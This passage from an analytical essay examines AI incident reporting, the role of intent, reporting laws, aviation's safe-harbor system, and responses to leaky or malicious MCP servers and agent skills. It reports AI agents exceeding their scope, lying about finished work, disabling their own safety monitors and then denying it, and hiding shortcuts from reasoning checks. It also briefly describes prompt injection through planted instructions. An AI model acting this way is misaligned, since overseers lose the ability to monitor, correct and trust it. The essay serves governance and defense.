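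In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) propose a reporting form with a field called "Attacker's Intent", where the reporter states whether there is evidence that someone "purposely caused the incident" by targeting the AI system's security. The field is meant to confirm that an event is an AI security incident, although their definition of such an incident doesn't mention an attacker. Half of the twelve experts they consulted had suggested recording intent.

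On the known facts, the answer for MCP-PDF2MD is no. But a later reader can't tell whether "no" means the reporter has evidence of an accident or has no evidence at all. The form doesn't yet cover AI agents or systems with several AI components, though an extension is in progress. The form is the basis for a reporting standard at ETSI, a European standards body.

| Scheme | What the filer decides about intent | Likely answer for MCP-PDF2MD |
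|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Whether the outcome was expected | Intentional for the upload, other for the omission, unintentional for the leak |
| CSETv0 | Whether the system acted as someone responsible for it expected | Deliberate or expected |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Nothing | No answer needed |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Whether there is evidence of a purposeful attack | No |

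So the same leak is "deliberate or expected" in one record and not purposeful in another, without either coder making a mistake. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, think several taxonomies can be useful because they serve different purposes. That seems right as long as nobody adds up the "intentional" entries from different schemes.

A record can also be useful without any judgment of intent. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, the standard catalog of software security flaws, collects no information on attackers. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a security vendor's list of incidents involving AI agents, concentrates on what the agent did, how it was made to do it, what it could reach and whether a safeguard worked. An outsider is much more likely to be able to establish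 these facts than to establish why an author wrote a sentence.

### What the counts of intentional incidents mean

Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and could code 1,480 by cause. Most of the other 245 (14%) contained too little information or didn't describe a risk. Of the coded risks, 35% were classed as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as other.

These percentages describe what people have written about AI risks, not how often anything happens. The coders recorded intent as each document presented it, without trying to infer it. Intent also overlapped heavily with entity. The documents attributed about two thirds of the intentional risks to humans and more than half of the unintentional ones to AI systems. Many of the documents evidently described people who misuse AI or AI systems that make mistakes. Careless people and models that knowingly break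 rules were less common.

Applying the same categories to real incidents gives different results. The AI Incident Database's MIT page shows automatic classifications for 988 incidents: 560 unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 other, so only about 1% had unclear intent. Under the CSETv0 scheme, in which two people classified each incident independently, 72 incidents were accidents, 4 were deliberate or expected, and 24 were unclear.

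The two sets contain different incidents and use different definitions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the automatic classifier is overconfident. Still, 1% is hard to believe. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database relies mostly on press coverage and other outside reports, and that its editors regard uncertainty about causes as unavoidable. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This shows that it classifies news stories much as experts do, but the journalists who wrote them may not have known what anyone intended.

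The overview now puts the intentional share of incidents at about half, and the repository's *Incident timeline* shows that share rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud and scams rose over the same period, and systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. A scammer who fakes a relative's voice acts on purpose, but the voice generator may work exactly as described, so the trend is poor evidence that component authors are becoming less honest. Reporting is also voluntary, and a striking deepfake is more likely to reach a newspaper than an outdated tool description.

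### METR's two scores

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, catalogs cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The June 2026 version of its catalog, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contained 44 cases. Each case gets one score for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and another for deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done.

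Scoring overreach and deception separately distinguishes cases that a single intent field would combine. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and reports this in full has a high overreach score and no deception score. One that stays within its permissions but lies about whether it finished the work has a high deception score and no overreach score. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

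Severity depends on what oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest of four tiers covers conduct within the task's bounds. Higher tiers cover agents that get around routine security or monitoring, and the top tier covers agents that resist an active investigation or shutdown. A Claude model then ranks the cases within each tier by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing or discover the deception. The tiers are useful to a security team because a case in a higher tier shows that routine checks would not be enough.

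The scores still depend partly on judgments about the agent's state of mind. The definition of overreach includes the word "knowingly", and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) classes choosing an approach because it lowers the risk of getting caught as deceptive behavior. The record can show that an agent erased a log, but it often doesn't show why the agent chose one approach over another.

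MCP-PDF2MD would probably not qualify for the catalog, because the model that called it could not have detected the upload and so did not knowingly exceed any limit. The catalog doesn't score tool developers.

The 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 from its own capability evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that took part in METR's risk assessment supplied the last two anonymously. A company that publishes more about its models will look worse in such a catalog. METR also left out tests designed to provoke bad behavior, and it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or kept to themselves.

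In none of the 44 cases did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That conclusion soon became outdated. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had disabled their own safety monitors, and METR warned that month that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. As of early November, METR's *Updates* page lists no new edition of the catalog.

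### When deception makes an incident reportable

A reporting law needs more precise categories than a voluntary database because it has to specify who must report what. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

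According to Sidhu and colleagues, three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

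Deception thus replaces harm as the reason to report. This makes sense, because a model that evades monitoring makes it harder for the developer to notice the next problem. But the wording leaves a difficult judgment to the developer, which has an interest in the answer. OpenAI couldn't explain why one of its agents had denied an action it took. A developer that attributes a similar episode to confusion may conclude that the model used no "deceptive techniques" and that there is nothing to report. A model that openly switches off its monitoring could also fall outside the clause, although the developer loses the same oversight. A duty to report any unauthorized interference with monitoring would be easier to apply, and the developer could investigate the cause afterward.

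Under the EU's AI Act, intent affects neither whether an incident must be reported nor how quickly. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not qualify, even if it resulted from a model's scheming. Reports are due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

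| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by accident | Reportable if it fits one of the three harm categories | Reportable if serious |
| Deception that hurt nobody | Reportable if it subverts the developer's oversight and materially raises catastrophic risk | Not reportable |
| What sets the deadline | Imminent danger | Type of harm |

In the European system, the company looks for causes later, when it investigates. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the EU had not yet described how to do one.

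New York has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of New York's law would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state whose law on advanced models covers incident reporting.

California's definition did not cover a hack by OpenAI's AI in 2026, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. An intrusion into another organization's systems can be serious, but it fits none of the four categories if it injures no one and does not deceive the model's developer. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law and "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The state announced its next steps toward mandatory safety standards in November.

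SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Because both conditions must hold, a sincere but careless developer is still liable, and the state doesn't have to prove that the developer lied.

Neither law's incident rules would require a report of the leaked contract, because a PDF converter is not a frontier model and is not usually a high-risk system. If the contract contained personal data, the law firm might have to notify a European data protection authority within 72 hours. The EU's definition of a personal data breach covers "accidental or unlawful" disclosure, so the firm could report before anyone knew why the description was wrong.

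### Sparing people who report their own mistakes

Intent can also affect what happens to the person who reports. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses. Aviation has had one for 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake. They told their company, but the warning never reached TWA.

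The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so since 1976 NASA has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. NASA removes the names and returns a dated slip, which proves that the person filed a report.
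3. NASA analyzes the account and publishes warnings. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the person meets certain conditions.

The violation must have been "inadvertent and not deliberate", and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. The person must also have filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

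In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court read "inadvertent" narrowly. A Western Airlines captain had landed a Boeing 737 in Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of Sheridan in 1979. He hadn't meant to, but the court refused him the waiver for inadvertent violations. It compared two people who spill coffee. One turns suddenly and knocks over the cup, which is inadvertent. The other has left the cup on the edge of a table, and that spill isn't inadvertent because the person chose to put the cup there, even without wanting it to spill. Similarly, a pilot who misreads an instrument acts inadvertently, but one who chooses not to look at it doesn't.

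By this test, an author who mistypes a description has acted inadvertently, but one who knows it is out of date and postpones the correction has not. An author who never rereads descriptions is harder to classify. If the author decided to skip that check, the case resembles that of the pilot who didn't look at the instruments.

Many safety specialists would treat that last author more gently. *Just culture*, an approach that the psychologist James Reason helped popularize in the 1990s, is meant to protect honest reporting without excusing everything. A widely used version by the engineer and lawyer David Marx distinguishes three kinds of behavior. Human error is a slip that nobody chose. At-risk behavior is a choice whose danger the person doesn't recognize or wrongly believes is justified. It is usually a habit that hasn't yet caused trouble, such as skipping a checklist that everyone else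 skips too. Recklessness has much the same meaning as in the *Model Penal Code*, and it is the only one of the three that calls for punishment.

The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting in civil aviation is similar. It protects people whose actions were in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts. So European law can protect some choices that the American waiver, as interpreted in *Ferguson*, would not.

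Under Marx's distinction, leaving a known gap in a description could be either at-risk behavior or recklessness. A maker who thinks an undisclosed usage counter is harmless shows at-risk behavior. One who realizes that confidential files are leaving users' computers and still puts off the correction is closer to recklessness.

### Does protection produce more reports, or more excuses?

Denmark provides the most striking evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from penalties if they reported an incident promptly. Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The increase presumably came from more reporting rather than more mistakes. But the same law made it an offense not to report, and there was no comparison group, so the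 increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

The American system has received around 100,000 reports a year in recent years, apart from a drop during the pandemic. Many people are willing to use it, but these totals don't show how many would have reported without the waiver. Michal Tamuz, who studied the system in the 1980s, found that reports increased after the FAA began using software to detect some violations automatically. This suggests that people value the protection most when they expect to be caught. If so, a waiver will do less to reveal mistakes that nobody else would notice.

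The FAA can't use a pilot's report to NASA when it decides whether to waive a penalty. It has to judge from other evidence, such as radar data, whether the violation was inadvertent. This limits the incentive the waiver creates to describe deliberate violations as accidents. Some pilots probably still describe events in a flattering way, and NASA generally doesn't verify what they write, so the reports are better evidence of what can go wrong than of why pilots acted as they did.

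Some false excuses may be an acceptable price. Suppose that 100 components have mismatches, 80 of them accidental and 20 deliberate. Without protection, authors report 10% of the accidental ones and none of the others, which makes 8 reports. With protection, they report 60% of the accidental mismatches and 30% of the deliberate ones, and call them all mistakes. The total is

$$0.6 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 20 = 54$$

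These rates are invented, but they illustrate the tradeoff. Six of the 54 reports, or 11%, give a false cause. Anyone who used the reports to measure how often authors lie would get a badly wrong answer. But users would learn about 54 mismatches instead of 8, and a warning about an undisclosed upload is equally useful whatever reason the author gives.

Aviation's practice of waiving penalties in exchange for reports may not transfer easily to AI components. The FAA knows who pilots are and can take away their licenses, but someone who publishes a free tool may be anonymous and face no penalty to waive. A marketplace could create a similar incentive by promising not to remove authors who disclose a mismatch before anyone else finds it. This would mostly attract honest authors, since someone using a tool to steal data would not want to draw attention to it.

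The FAA's approach fits companies better. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a large developer has staff who could report to an outside body. The law already has one office receive the reports and another, the attorney general, seek the fines. But as enacted it has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver, so a developer that reports an embarrassing incident has to trust that the state won't use the report against it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. Barring the state from using a company's promptly filed report to punish it would serve that purpose, and the state could still act on evidence it obtained elsewhere.

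## Should the response to an incident depend on intent?

Two MCP servers leaked their users' data in 2025. One leak was an accident, and the other was almost certainly theft. Responders handled them in much the same way at first but quite differently afterward.

### Asana's bug

Asana, which sells project management software, released its MCP server on May 1, 2025. The server let AI assistants such as ChatGPT look up a customer's projects and tasks. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), the server had a bug, apparently from the start, that could show one organization's data to users in another. Asana discovered the bug on June 4, took the server offline and fixed the code. UpGuard knew of no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or read another organization's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected about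 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers.

Asana notified those customers on June 16, 12 days after the discovery. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status notices, shows that Asana had described the outage as "maintenance" until that day. The server came back on June 17, and customers had to reconnect it by hand. Asana let them request logs and asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else.

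Asana's mistake seems to have been honest, but its status notices were not very candid. Asana may have needed time to work out who was affected. Meanwhile, a customer whose AI summaries contained another company's data had no reason to look for it.

### One line in an email tool

The postmark-mcp package appeared on September 15, 2025, on npm, the main public repository of JavaScript packages. Its developer had copied an MCP server made by Postmark, an email delivery service, and published it under the same name. Two days later, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent hidden copies of outgoing emails to an address on a domain that seems to belong to the developer. The security company Koi noticed the change and contacted the developer, who deleted the package without replying. By then it had 1,643 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2025).

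Some accounts make the incident sound bigger than the evidence shows. Koi describes a tool that users came to trust over 15 clean versions before it began stealing their emails, but Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates all of the versions to within about two days. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day assumes that a fifth of the downloads were in active use and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which Koi admits is guesswork. Koi also says the tool copied every email, but in the code of version 1.0.18, which Snyk published in full, the extra line affects ordinary emails and not those built from templates.

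Both Koi and Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) doubt that anyone will ever learn the developer's motive. The line could conceivably have been left over from testing, since a developer might well send test emails to their own address, but the borrowed name, the silence and the quick deletion make theft much more likely. Users didn't have to settle the question before acting.

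### The same first steps

The table compares what Asana and its customers did with what security companies and Postmark advised users of postmark-mcp to do.

| Step | Asana | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the leak | Take the server offline | Uninstall the package and block the receiving domain |
| Find out what leaked | Request logs and look for other organizations' data | Search email logs for the extra recipient |
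| Limit further harm | Delete data that belongs to others | Replace passwords and keys sent by email |
| Deal with the component | Repair it and reconnect by hand | Remove it permanently |
| Check the author's other work | No general warning | Check the developer's 31 other packages and consider removing them |

The first two steps have the same purpose in both columns. Who can carry them out depends on where the component runs. Asana ran its own server, so it could stop the leak for everyone at once. Copies of postmark-mcp ran on users' computers and kept running after the developer deleted the package from npm.

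Intent begins to matter in the third step because it affects whether the recipient will cooperate. Asana could ask other customers to delete what they had received, and most of them probably had no use for it. Users of postmark-mcp couldn't rely on a thief to do the same, so they had to replace the stolen passwords. A cautious Asana customer with passwords in its project notes might also have replaced them, since it couldn't be sure who had read them.

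### Repair, trust and the search for more harm

Asana's customers accepted a repair from the company that had made the mistake. Repairing postmark-mcp would have been even simpler, because deleting one line would have stopped the copying. Snyk considers version 1.0.15 harmless, but the advice was to uninstall the package rather than go back to that version. A developer who added the line once could add it again, or put something similar where nobody had looked.

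Intent doesn't explain all of this difference. Asana is an established company with contracts and engineers, while the developer of postmark-mcp, a free package, didn't answer questions. Users might have had to abandon the package even if the line had been a mistake.

Snyk's advice about the developer's 31 other packages was a precaution, in case a backdoor appeared in one of them next. An honest author's other work can deserve a check too, because Shi and colleagues found that servers with several mismatched tools usually repeated the same kind of mismatch. After an honest mistake, it makes sense to look for the same mistake elsewhere, but after a deception an investigator has to consider any kind of harmful code, including code that a future update might add.

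A known gap calls for an intermediate response. The maker's other descriptions may be equally unreliable, so users should test them. But users have no particular reason to expect hidden code, and they can probably trust the maker to fix the gap once somebody insists.

Deception is also a reason to search beyond a single author name. One actor was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills found by Liu and colleagues, and 83 of those 85 both collected access keys and downloaded outside code, a combination found in only 5 of the other 72. Another family of malicious skills came from three publishers that used the same packages and infrastructure. An operator who removed only one publisher's skills would have missed the rest, so it is better to search for shared code and servers as well.

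The search can usually be narrower after an accident than after a deliberate act. Asana, for example, knew which customers had used the server between May 1 and June 4. A postmark-mcp user who had sent only template emails should check the email logs even if the published code suggests that nothing leaked, because a hostile developer might have put something different in another version. Relying on the published code would be reasonable after an accident.

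An incident can involve an attacker even when the component's author is honest. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for unintentional flaws in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub. They confirmed 315 skills in which an agent's input could run as a command. An attacker can exploit such a flaw by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The researchers reproduced 22 of these flaws in a sandbox and exploited 21 of them.

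In tests, a live agent ran the planted commands in 48.5% of 200 sampled skills, but nearly always in its own command line before the skill started. The commands reached the flaw in the skill in only 5% of cases. Still, once an accidental flaw is found, someone has to check whether an attacker found it first.

### Whom to tell first

Security researchers usually report an unintentional flaw privately and give the developer time to fix it, because publishing the details would help attackers. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers reachable over the internet, reports 68 vulnerabilities filed as security advisories, with 19 made public and 49 still withheld under a 90-day embargo.

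This practice assumes that the author wants to protect users. A deceptive author who is warned can destroy evidence while users remain exposed. Koi had already studied postmark-mcp when the developer deleted it, so the deletion did little to hide what had happened. Someone who wrote to the developer before saving a copy might have lost the evidence. Liu and colleagues reported the malicious skills they had found to the marketplaces, which could remove them without the developers' cooperation.

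When the cause is unclear, it makes sense to save the evidence first and then tell the marketplace and the author at the same time. A long embargo is harder to justify when the mismatch is already leaking data. A security flaw may do no harm until an attacker finds it, but a tool with an undisclosed upload sends out another document every time somebody uses it, so its users need to know soon even if the author is honest.

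### How often do removal and repair happen?

Liu and colleagues reported 157 malicious skills, and 147 were gone from the marketplaces by the time they submitted their paper. The marketplaces later dealt with the other ten. Liu and colleagues describe the skills as "removed or deindexed". A deindexed skill is no longer listed on a marketplace, but its files may still be available in the original repository.

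Repairs of ordinary flaws are less complete. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. Developers had addressed 41 of them (77%), but attackers could still exploit four of the 41. Repairs took 37 days on average, and the unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days.

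These figures don't prove that people take malice more seriously than mistakes, because a marketplace can delist a skill in minutes, while a repair needs an author who is still interested and can write working code. Li, Guo and colleagues found that skill authors rarely fix outdated dependencies with known flaws. Some of that neglect is harmless, because an agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3% of the affected skills.

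An honest author's repair can also fail, so someone should test the component again afterward. Markdownify, an MCP server, has a tool that converts web pages to Markdown. The tool would also fetch pages from the private network of the machine it ran on, which an outsider shouldn't be able to see. A contributor added a filter for private addresses, but a user pointed out that it could be bypassed in ways already known from the project the filter came from. Shi, Fu and colleagues therefore call such changes "mitigations" rather than fixes.

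### When the component is a model

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

A developer in this position has to act before it knows the cause. It can restore the monitoring, move the controls out of the agents' reach and review everything the agents did in the meantime. It can also save the logs and an unchanged copy of the model. These steps make sense whether the agents misunderstood their instructions or were trying to escape oversight.

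Retraining depends much more on the cause. If the agents misunderstood, the developer can write clearer instructions and train the model on examples in which the right response is to leave the monitoring alone and ask a person. This fix is comparable to Asana's repair, and new tests should show whether it worked.

If the agents were evading oversight to pursue some other goal, the same training could make matters worse by teaching the model to avoid getting caught while leaving the goal intact. Something similar happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, and the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned. The developer would need to find out what in the training had rewarded evasion, and might have to return to an earlier version of the model. It would also need to keep some tests out of training, because a model can learn to pass the tests it trains on.

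If the cause was deception, the model's other work would also be in doubt, much as the hidden line in postmark-mcp cast doubt on 31 other packages. The model may have written code, graded other models or produced training data for a successor. Checking all of that could cost far more than retraining the model, so a developer has a strong financial reason to prefer the benign explanation.

If the developer saves a copy of the model first, it can restrict or retrain the model in use right away while investigators keep running experiments on the copy to learn the cause, which they couldn't do with a human author. The developer should also expect its diagnosis to change, as Anthropic's did after its models broke into real systems.

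### What is it worth to know the cause?

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows when the cause is worth investigating before choosing a response. A marketplace finds a mismatch in a component. Asking the author to repair it costs 1, and removing it and investigating costs 10. If the author is deceptive, a repair leaves them free to do more damage, and users lose a further 500. Let $p$ be the probability of deception. The expected costs are

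$$C_{\text{repair}} = 1 + 500p, \qquad C_{\text{removal}} = 10$$

If the chance of deception is 5%, repair leads to an average loss of 26, so the marketplace should remove the component even though its author is probably honest. Repair is better only if the chance is below 1.8%.

Now suppose that the marketplace could learn the cause before deciding. It would repair the component in the 95% of cases where the author is honest and remove it in the other 5%. The expected cost would be

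$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.45$$

This is 8.55 less than the cost of removal, so the marketplace should be willing to pay up to 8.55 to learn the cause first.

If containment through access limits reduces the further loss from 500 to 20, repair becomes the better choice, with an average total loss of $1 + 20 \times 0.05 = 2$. Learning the cause would reduce that average to 1.45, so it is worth only 0.55.

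Containment alone reduces the expected cost from 10 to 2. That saving of 8 is nearly as much as the marketplace would gain from perfect knowledge of the author's intent, and access limits are usually much easier to obtain than that knowledge. The example leaves out the cost of the limits, but they would be worthwhile if they cost less than 8.

The benefit depends on how likely deception is.

| Chance of deception | Best choice if the further loss is 500 | Value of knowing the cause | Best choice if the further loss is 20 | Value of knowing the cause |
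|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Repair | 4.91 | Repair | 0.11 |
| 5% | Removal | 8.55 | Repair | 0.55 |
| 50% | Removal | 4.50 | Removal | 4.50 |

In the last row, containment doesn't change the value of knowing the cause, because the marketplace would remove the component with or without containment, and knowing the cause would let it avoid removing honest ones. So good containment makes intent less urgent when deception is unlikely, but intent remains important when there is already strong evidence of deception.

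Real investigations are also less reliable than the example assumes. Suppose that a quick look at the component's history flags 80% of deceptive authors but also 10% of honest ones. With a 5% chance of deception and a further loss of 500, the marketplace would remove the flagged components and repair the rest. Its expected loss would be about 7.2, which is about 2.8 lower than without the check. Perfect knowledge would reduce the loss by three times as much.

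With the loss contained at 20, the same check is worth nothing, because the marketplace would repair the component whatever the check found. Even a flagged component has only about a 30% chance of being deceptive, and repair remains the better choice until that chance reaches 45%.

### The costs of waiting and of false accusation

An investigation takes time, and the leak may continue meanwhile if the component stays in use. If the component goes offline, its users lose the service, as Asana's customers did for 13 days. If each day of waiting in the example adds a loss of 1, the marketplace should wait at most eight days to learn the cause without containment, and not even one day with it.

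The example also ignores what removal does to an honest author. Suppose that the marketplace announces every removal as a case of malware, and that this costs an honest author 20 in lost reputation and work. The expected cost of removal rises to

$$10 + 0.95 \times 20 = 29$$

Repair without containment costs 26, so it now looks better, even though it leaves users exposed to a deceptive author in one case out of 20. The marketplace can avoid this choice by suspending the component without accusing anyone, which protects users just as well and spares an honest author most of the harm.

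False accusations are a practical risk. Liu and colleagues could not confirm malice in 605 of the skills that behaved suspiciously in their tests. Most of those were legitimate tools, such as password managers and software for testing a company's defenses. A marketplace that banned every suspicious skill as malware would have wronged far more innocent authors than it caught malicious ones. The researchers withheld authors' names even in confirmed cases and made no public accusations about ambiguous tools.

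People can also blame the wrong party. The package postmark-mcp carried Postmark's name, and Snyk at first didn't know whether an attacker had compromised the company's own repository. Postmark had to explain in its *Security Alert* that it had "absolutely nothing to do with" the package. People who had installed it needed to remove it immediately, whoever had written the extra line.

A first notice can describe what the component does without addressing the author's intent. For MCP-PDF2MD, a marketplace could write that the tool sends the whole file to an outside server, that the text given to the model doesn't mention this, and that users should stop converting confidential documents until they decide whether they accept it. Users could act on that notice at once, and the marketplace wouldn't have to retract it if the author turned out to be honest.
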